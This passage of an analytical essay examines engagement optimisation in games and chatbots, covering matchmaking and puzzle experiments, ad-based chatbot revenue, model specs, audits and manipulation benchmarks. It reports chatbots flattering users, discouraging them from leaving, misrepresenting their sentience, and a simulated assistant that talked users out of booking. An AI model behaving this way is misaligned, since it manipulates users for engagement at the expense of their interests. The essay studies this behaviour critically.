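Allcott and colleagues told participants about the payments three weeks before they began, and participants correctly predicted that cutting down would leave them with weaker habits. Acting on that knowledge would have meant cutting down before the payments started, but their early reduction was only 12 percent as large as the model predicts for people who take full account of their habits. Players who are told how a game influences them may likewise understand it and still not change their behaviour.

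### The most exposed users

An average doesn't show how strongly the people most at risk are affected. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

Suppose a tuned game lowers the welfare of 5 percent of its players by half a standard deviation and leaves everyone else unaffected. Average welfare falls by only 0.025 standard deviations. A company would need about 25,000 answers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop. If it knew in advance who the 5 percent were, it would need only 63 answers from them in each group.

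It is hard to know which groups of users to check. Past buyers, people who play late at night and people who have set limits are reasonable candidates. A company should choose the groups before it sees the results, because anyone who checks 20 groups afterwards can expect about one false alarm.

### Waiting longer

Some conflicts between engagement and users' interests disappear when the company measures engagement for longer. When Facebook sent people fewer notifications, visits fell at first, then recovered and eventually rose above their old level, so a short test would have made the extra notifications look useful. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a system for Twitter that accounted for each notification's effect over several days instead of a single session. In a live test, it sent significantly fewer notifications than the existing system and kept engagement the same.

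This is a good argument for long holdouts like the nine-month one in Runge's study of sales. Companies that can't wait can try to predict long-run results from early data, as Runge recommends in his guide to experiments. But retention after a year still measures use, so if part of that use is habit, a longer test will count the habit as a success.

### Reasons not to assume harm

We can't assume that more play is generally bad for people. Vuorre and colleagues at the University of Oxford combined publishers' logs for seven games with surveys of nearly 39,000 players over six weeks. They found that the effect of playing time on wellbeing was probably too small for players to notice, and they couldn't distinguish it from zero. An earlier Oxford study of two games found that people who played more reported slightly higher wellbeing.

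Experiments on social media also find small effects. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut their use by 39 percent, an index of wellbeing rose by only 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety didn't change detectably. The researchers estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year in total. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to Americans. Those estimates use the standard measure, which is how much people would have to be paid to quit alone, so Bursztyn and colleagues would object that they are too high.

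This evidence makes it unlikely that a few extra rounds a week do the average player much damage. It doesn't show that any particular optimiser is harmless, because the Oxford studies measured hours of play, and an hour that a player chose freely may differ from one that software induced her to play. General wellbeing is also a coarse measure, since a person can be happy with her life and still regret spending an evening on a puzzle game.

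### When the test changes other people's games

Tuning one person's game can affect other people's, but all the measures so far assume it doesn't. It did in a mobile role-playing game in which players form teams of up to 30. *Algorithmic Assortative Matching on a Digital Social Medium* (López Vargas, Runge and Zhang, 2022) tested software that decided which teams a newcomer could see.

Zhang (2020), in *Essays on Experimental Evidence of Peer Influence*, describes how the software recommended teams in an earlier version of the study. A typical player could join a team after about half an hour, and at that point the software predicted how much the player would spend in the next 30 days. It also gave every team an activity score, based on how many members were active, how often they played together, how many messages and gifts they exchanged, and how much they spent. The software labelled about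 70 percent of newcomers "likely payers". The label was loose, since only around 6 percent of players bought anything in their first 37 days. Likely payers saw only the more active teams, and everyone else saw only the less active ones. The company switched the system on and off every three days for six weeks, and newcomers who arrived while it was off saw a random list of teams.

According to Runge, newcomers played 12 percent more rounds with the system, sent 16 percent more messages and brought in 3 percent more revenue. A company that compared only newcomers would have called this a clear success. But less engaged communities became even less engaged. When the software sent a keen newcomer to an active team, quiet teams didn't get that player.

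Such losses can outweigh the gains. Suppose 1,000 newcomers would each have played 10 rounds, and matching raises that by 12 percent, adding 1,200 rounds. If 5,000 people in quiet teams were also playing 10 rounds each and cut back by 3 percent, the game loses 1,500 rounds. Total play falls by 300 rounds, even though the test shows a 12 percent increase.

It is uncertain how badly the quiet teams suffered. The company kept switching the system on and off for everyone, so there was no group of teams without it to use as a comparison. Zhang's thesis also presents some negative regression figures as the damage to quiet teams, but under the formula she gives, they are differences between quiet and active teams. Combined correctly, the figures imply that when the number of likely payers joining a quiet team rose by 1 percent, revenue per member rose by about 0.1 percent and participation in weekly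 events fell by about 0.05 percent. This is consistent with quiet teams losing revenue because keen newcomers went elsewhere, but it doesn't measure the loss. The published paper, which adds a model-based analysis, still reports that these teams suffered.

Runge says the team discussed fairness at length and decided that the outcome was acceptable in a game. A keen player whom the software misjudged could leave and would see active teams at the second attempt. This protects the misjudged newcomer, but not the people left behind in the quiet team. López Vargas and colleagues describe the results as a conflict between managing a platform for profit and managing it equitably.

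A cleaner test would assign whole clusters of players, such as all those in one region, to the same version. Runge's guide recommends such designs for social features. They are expensive, because players in a cluster resemble one another and so each provides less new information. The number of players needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the cluster size and ρ is the correlation between players in the same cluster. With clusters of 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 11.

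### What to add to the puzzle-game trial

The trial of easier puzzles is a good candidate for a better test because players couldn't affect one another's boards and the randomly assigned groups were already large, with about 139,000 players under the new rule and 191,000 on ordinary boards.

The company would mainly need to add one survey question. A measure of general wellbeing is too blunt to detect the effect of the new rule, which added only about 17 minutes of play a month. The company could instead ask, "Looking back over the past month, do you wish you had spent less time on this game?" It should send the question to everyone 30 days after they enter the trial, including people who have stopped playing.

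To compare the share who say yes in the two groups, the company needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

replies per group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and 7.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual standard. The table assumes that 20 percent of players with ordinary boards have regrets.

| Who answers | Regret with the new rule | Replies needed per group |
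|---|---|---|
| All players | 22% | 6,500 |
| All players | 21% | 25,600 |
| Past buyers | 26% | 770 |

A one-point rise in regret is the more realistic target for players as a whole. The new rule brought back only about one extra player in 50 within two weeks. If half of these players wished they hadn't returned, regret would rise by one point. If 10 percent of players replied, the company would get about 14,000 answers from the group with the new rule. That is more than enough to detect a two-point rise, but detecting a one-point rise would require a reply rate of nearly 20 percent.

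With a one-in-ten reply rate, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points either way, so finding that equal shares of the two groups report regret would still rule out all but a small rise in regret.

The bigger threat is bias, because the new rule keeps more people playing, and people who are still playing are more likely to answer. The company should pay a random sample of non-responders in both groups, perhaps 2,000 in each, and check whether their answers differ.

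Two additions would help explain the result. The company could let half of each group set a daily limit a day ahead. It could also give a third group the easier boards openly, with a switch to turn them off, and ask players who used the switch whether they disliked the help itself or the idea of being drawn back in.

Past buyers, whose spending seems to have risen most, need a separate survey. They made up about 1 percent of players, only some 1,400 with the new rule and 1,900 without it. If half of them answered for $5 each, the company could detect a rise in regret from 20 to 26 percent, but not one much smaller. The payments would cost about $8,000, while the new rule brought in only about $10,000 in extra revenue over 30 days. Paying in game coins would be much cheaper, but free coins could change how much both groups spent afterwards.

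## What carries over from games to chatbots

A chatbot company could ask its users almost the same question about regret that was proposed for the puzzle game. Other lessons from games are harder to apply, because people use chatbots for advice as well as amusement, and a chatbot can influence them in many more ways.

### Lessons that probably hold

Short tests are likely to mislead chatbot companies even more than game studios. In linxiagong's account of "rage retention", some patterns of results brought players back the same day but eventually drove them away. The studio could at least see in its logs that those players had stopped playing. If a chatbot encourages someone to resign from a good job, the consequences happen outside the app, and that person may even use the chatbot more to look for work.

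An optimiser can also spot a susceptible moment more easily in a conversation than in a game. A matchmaker has to infer a player's mood from a losing streak, while chatbot users often describe their feelings and say when they are leaving. OpenAI's *Ad policies* define "personal vulnerability" to include grief, loneliness and serious financial hardship, all of which people mention directly to chatbots.

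*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) labelled messages in real conversations and estimated how long each conversation continued afterwards, adjusting for how far through it the message came. Conversations went on more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and apparently over 50 percent longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and an infatuated user would probably write a lot whatever the chatbot said. But a reward model like Chai's learns from correlations, so it could score declarations of love highly even if they did nothing to keep people talking.

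Users who are predicted to quit aren't necessarily easy to sway. The easier-puzzles trial used a rule to target people who were playing little, and within two weeks it had brought back only one extra player in 50. The rest would have returned or stayed away regardless. To find the people it can influence, a company needs a randomised test that compares how different users respond.

Neither players nor chatbot users can see the tuning. Someone chatting on Chai's app could read every word of a reply but not the three drafts the software rejected. This makes holdouts at least as useful for chatbots as for games. Suppose an update raises the share of users who regret following the chatbot's advice from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. The company couldn't detect this from any single conversation, because some people regret following advice from either version. By the formula used for the puzzle game, it would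 need about 163,000 answers from each group to detect the increase. That is less than 0.02 percent of the more than 1 billion weekly users reported in OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Among that many users, the update would lead about a million more people to regret following the chatbot's advice.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A matchmaker with 100 people waiting can give any one of them 99 possible opponents. Electronic Arts' puzzle game had 100 starting boards for a level, few enough for engineers to test each one. Even if a chatbot had only two sensible choices for each word of a 100-word reply, it could write about 10^30 different replies. Nobody can check them all, so training may produce tactics that no engineer considered, as when the simulated booking assistant learned to talk users out of booking.

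More choice probably also allows larger effects. In Electronic Arts' matchmaking simulation, the best pairings would have made the average session about 0.8 percent longer. Chai made conversations 24 percent longer by choosing among only four drafts. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first comes from a simulation and the second from a live test of a very different product.

In a match, one player's win is another's loss, but a better answer for one chatbot user takes nothing away from other users. Chatbot experiments are therefore easier to interpret than matchmaking experiments, because the groups being compared seldom affect each other. People outside the conversation can still be harmed. If a chatbot takes the user's side in a quarrel with a friend, the friend may never get an apology, and that harm won't appear in the company's logs or user surveys.

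People also expect different things from games and assistants. They play games for fun, and hidden help can add to it, which is why the father who lets his daughter win at draughts seems harmless. Someone who asks an assistant about a business plan wants to know whether it will work, and secretly inflated praise could cost them their savings. Covert tuning is therefore harder to excuse in an assistant. Companion chatbots are somewhere in between, since a person who asks one to play a jealous vampire may be getting exactly what they want.

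Researchers can read what a chatbot writes, which for them is its most useful difference from a game. In a game, a weak opponent might be the result of chance, a short queue or an attempt to stop the player quitting, and the match looks the same in each case. But a chatbot that hints at a secret whenever someone says goodbye looks suspicious after a few conversations.

The training objective also affects which faults a chatbot develops. Training on approval favours flattery, as with GPT-4o, while training for longer conversations favours replies that discourage users from leaving. Training for return visits should discourage the clingiest replies to a goodbye but could encourage dependence. A company that earned commission on sales could make more from a two-message chat that ended in an expensive purchase than from an hour of conversation. Break reminders might help people end long conversations,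 but they don't address flattery or biased shopping advice.

### How chatbot companies earn money

Under a flat subscription, each extra conversation costs the company money. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each conversation costs 2 cents to run. The company keeps $18 after 100 conversations and $14 after 300. It wants the subscriber to renew, but it gains nothing directly from the extra 200 conversations. Suppose instead that a free user sees advertisements worth 3 cents per conversation. After running costs, the company makes $1 from 100 conversations and $3 from 300, so it has a reason to encourage more of them.

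Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called ads a "last resort" in October 2024 and said they "somewhat fundamentally misalign" users' incentives with the company's, according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026). OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* explains that they appear on the free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan, and that free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages. Microsoft's Copilot carried ads before ChatGPT did, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*.

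By the end of August, ads in ChatGPT were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is about $1 a year per weekly user, whereas Playtika earns 89 cents per active user per day. Ads bring in 2.5 percent of OpenAI's total revenue, according to 정's *챗GPT, 200일 만에 연간 환산 광고매출 10억달러 돌파* (2026). So for now, OpenAI has much more to lose from annoying its subscribers than to gain from keeping free users talking. But the ads are spreading quickly, from about 40 countries at the start of September to 89 in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

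These ads may reward good timing more than long use. OpenAI says in its help pages that its system selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes", and advertisers can ask it to aim for views, clicks or conversions such as purchases. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* argues that relevant options have real value when people are "close to a decision". Playtika gives investors much the same description of its own offers.

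*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model finds those moments by working out what the user wants over several messages, after which advertisers compete in an auction. EconoTimes reports that this system runs separately from the one that writes replies. If so, an advertiser can't buy a more favourable answer. The separation protects less well against gradual change, because OpenAI could still learn which styles of reply lead to more ad clicks and train future models to use them. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model trained to earn advertising revenue. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has trained such a model.

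Anthropic has promised to keep ads out of its chatbot, Claude. *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from the replies would create an incentive to maximise how long people stay and how often they return, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. The company earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, but subscriptions still give it a reason to keep people coming back, because those who stop opening an app eventually cancel. The promise is also good marketing, and Anthropic built an advertising campaign on it. The company has not ruled out changing the policy, and says only that it would explain why.

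Anthropic plans for Claude to handle purchases, but says the user, not an advertiser, should initiate them. The rule is sensible, but a user who asks for running shoes still can't see why the chatbot recommends one pair over another.

### What they promise and what they have measured

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It adds that OpenAI watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Game publishers draw the same conclusion from return visits, although people also come back out of habit. OpenAI's later advertising principles say that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, gives a deliberately cynical reading that the pledge's wording allows, in which the company will optimise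 for retention, then conversion, then revenue per user.

OpenAI also publishes a rulebook for its models, the Model Spec. The October 2025 version forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for the company (OpenAI, 2025). For example, if a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, the assistant should say that the free plan may be enough. This rule governs what the model tries to do, which isn't the same as what the company rewards in training.

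OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) goes further, with a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That leaves OpenAI to decide which time is beneficial. The company acknowledges that some of its commitments concern training intent and go beyond directly measurable behaviour. Outsiders therefore can't verify those commitments by testing replies.

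A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, either. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models against their developers' own rules, notes that OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update.

OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested how well the company's models follow the rules. On 596 short prompts, GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. GPT-5 Thinking also did the grading, so it may have favoured replies like its own. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it matters in practice. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that about 70 percent of consumer use is unrelated to work, but this figure doesn't measure whether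 the chatbot serves people well.

Chai and Meta openly pursue engagement with their companion chatbots, and both have published live tests of how much their methods increase it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have published comparable experiments, so most of what outsiders know about engagement tuning comes from companies that practise it openly. None of the four has published a randomised test of whether such tuning leaves users better off.

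### Long holdouts

A company that tests each new model only against the previous one can miss a change that builds up slowly over many releases. Meta tested its AI characters this way, in seven-day tests. Suppose each of eight releases raises the share of users who feel dependent on the chatbot by 0.5 percentage points. Each test might miss such a small change, but comparing users of the latest release with a group kept on the original version would show the total rise of 4 percentage points.

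Runge's nine-month holdout in a free game shows that long tests are feasible, but such tests also need to measure users' welfare, which the easier-puzzles trial didn't. OpenAI might still have missed the flattery in a longer test of the GPT-4o update if it had continued to judge the update mainly by thumbs-up ratings.

It would be wrong to keep people on an old chatbot that gave worse medical advice just to preserve the comparison. A company could instead give the holdout group the new model without the training that uses ratings or return visits. Training and running a second model would be expensive, but it would isolate the effect of the omitted training much better.

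The company should announce what it will measure before the test begins. Otherwise, it can leave out unfavourable results when it publishes. Activision's 2024 paper on Call of Duty left out the comparison of fun ratings.

### Audits of what training rewards

An auditor with access to Chai's training code in 2023 would have seen at once that it rewarded continued conversation. Similar access would probably settle the argument over Marvel Rivals. But the rule in the easier-puzzles trial didn't include spending, so an auditor who read it could not have predicted that past buyers would account for so much of the extra revenue.

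Audits of chatbots would also have to cover decisions about which models to release. Suppose a company trains ten versions whose monthly return rates differ by chance, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and releases the one with the highest rate. On average, that version will be about 0.8 points above the mean. If the company does this eight times, each time starting from the last version released, the return rate rises by about 6 points, even though no training signal rewarded retention. OpenAI has said that it pays attention to return visits, so an auditor could reasonably ask whether they influence which models it releases.

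The findings need to be public. After the FIFA lawsuit, outsiders had only Electronic Arts' own account of what the plaintiffs had learned.

### Data for researchers

The easier-puzzles trial is the best argument for giving company data to outside researchers. Ascarza and colleagues could work out where the extra money came from only because the company shared its records of which players were randomly assigned to each version.

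Chat logs are much more private than records of puzzle rounds. In its post on advertising, Anthropic says an appreciable share of conversations with Claude involve sensitive or deeply personal matters. Researchers could learn a lot without reading the conversations if companies used software to label them and shared random assignments, usage totals and survey answers.

### Benchmarks for manipulative replies

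Researchers can test chatbots without the companies' cooperation by sending messages and grading the replies. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote questions designed to bring out particular dark patterns. To test for user retention, they posed as someone who has had a bad day and wants a friend. To test for brand bias, they asked which chatbot is best.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) bases its test of chatbots on messages that real users sent to ChatGPT. The researchers filtered 1.4 million English prompts down to 322 and had language models rewrite others to make replies more likely to break the test's rules, which gave 969 messages in total. Claude-Opus-4.6 then checked the replies against nine rules. One forbids "engagement hooks", which are tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependency beyond what the user asked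 for. Others cover flattery, invented personal experiences and a chatbot's failure to say that it is an AI when a user seems to think it is human.

The table shows how often four models released in September 2026 broke the rules. The first figure for Gemini is calculated from its results on the real and rewritten messages.

| Model | All checks | Real messages only |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 (xAI) | 13.8% | 14.6% |
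| GPT-6-Astra (OpenAI) | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 (Anthropic) | 28.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (Google) | about 34% | 39.9% |

The test concentrates on difficult cases, so these figures don't measure how often chatbots manipulate people in everyday use. Each check exists because at least one older model had broken that rule in reply to that message. The rules also cover fairly innocent habits, such as a chatbot writing "we" as if it were human. The comparison between models is still informative, and judges from two other companies produced nearly the same ranking. The ranking doesn't closely follow the companies' business models, since Anthropic, which has no ads, did worse than OpenAI, which has them.

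Models can improve quickly. Grok-3, only 19 months older than Grok-4.7, broke the rules in 67.3 percent of checks. Companies could in principle have trained on the public messages, so Huang and colleagues also kept 229 longer conversations secret. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra still had the lowest rates in these conversations, at 20.1 and 24.0 percent. Two older Claude models fell from fifth and sixth place on first replies to 11th and 14th in the longer conversations, mainly because they flattered people and imitated human speech more, a drop that a test of single replies would not have shown.

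No benchmark of this kind could have settled the matchmaking disputes, because a pairing of players has no text to grade. A benchmark that covered flattery would very likely have caught the GPT-4o update, because the fault was plain in the model's wording. It could easily miss a system like Chai's if researchers tested the underlying model and not the app, since the app's reward model chose which draft people saw. It could also miss a chatbot that treats a few vulnerable users differently, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, unless the test included users like them. For the same reason, the looser matching in Call of Duty would have looked like an improvement to anyone who tested it only on the best players.
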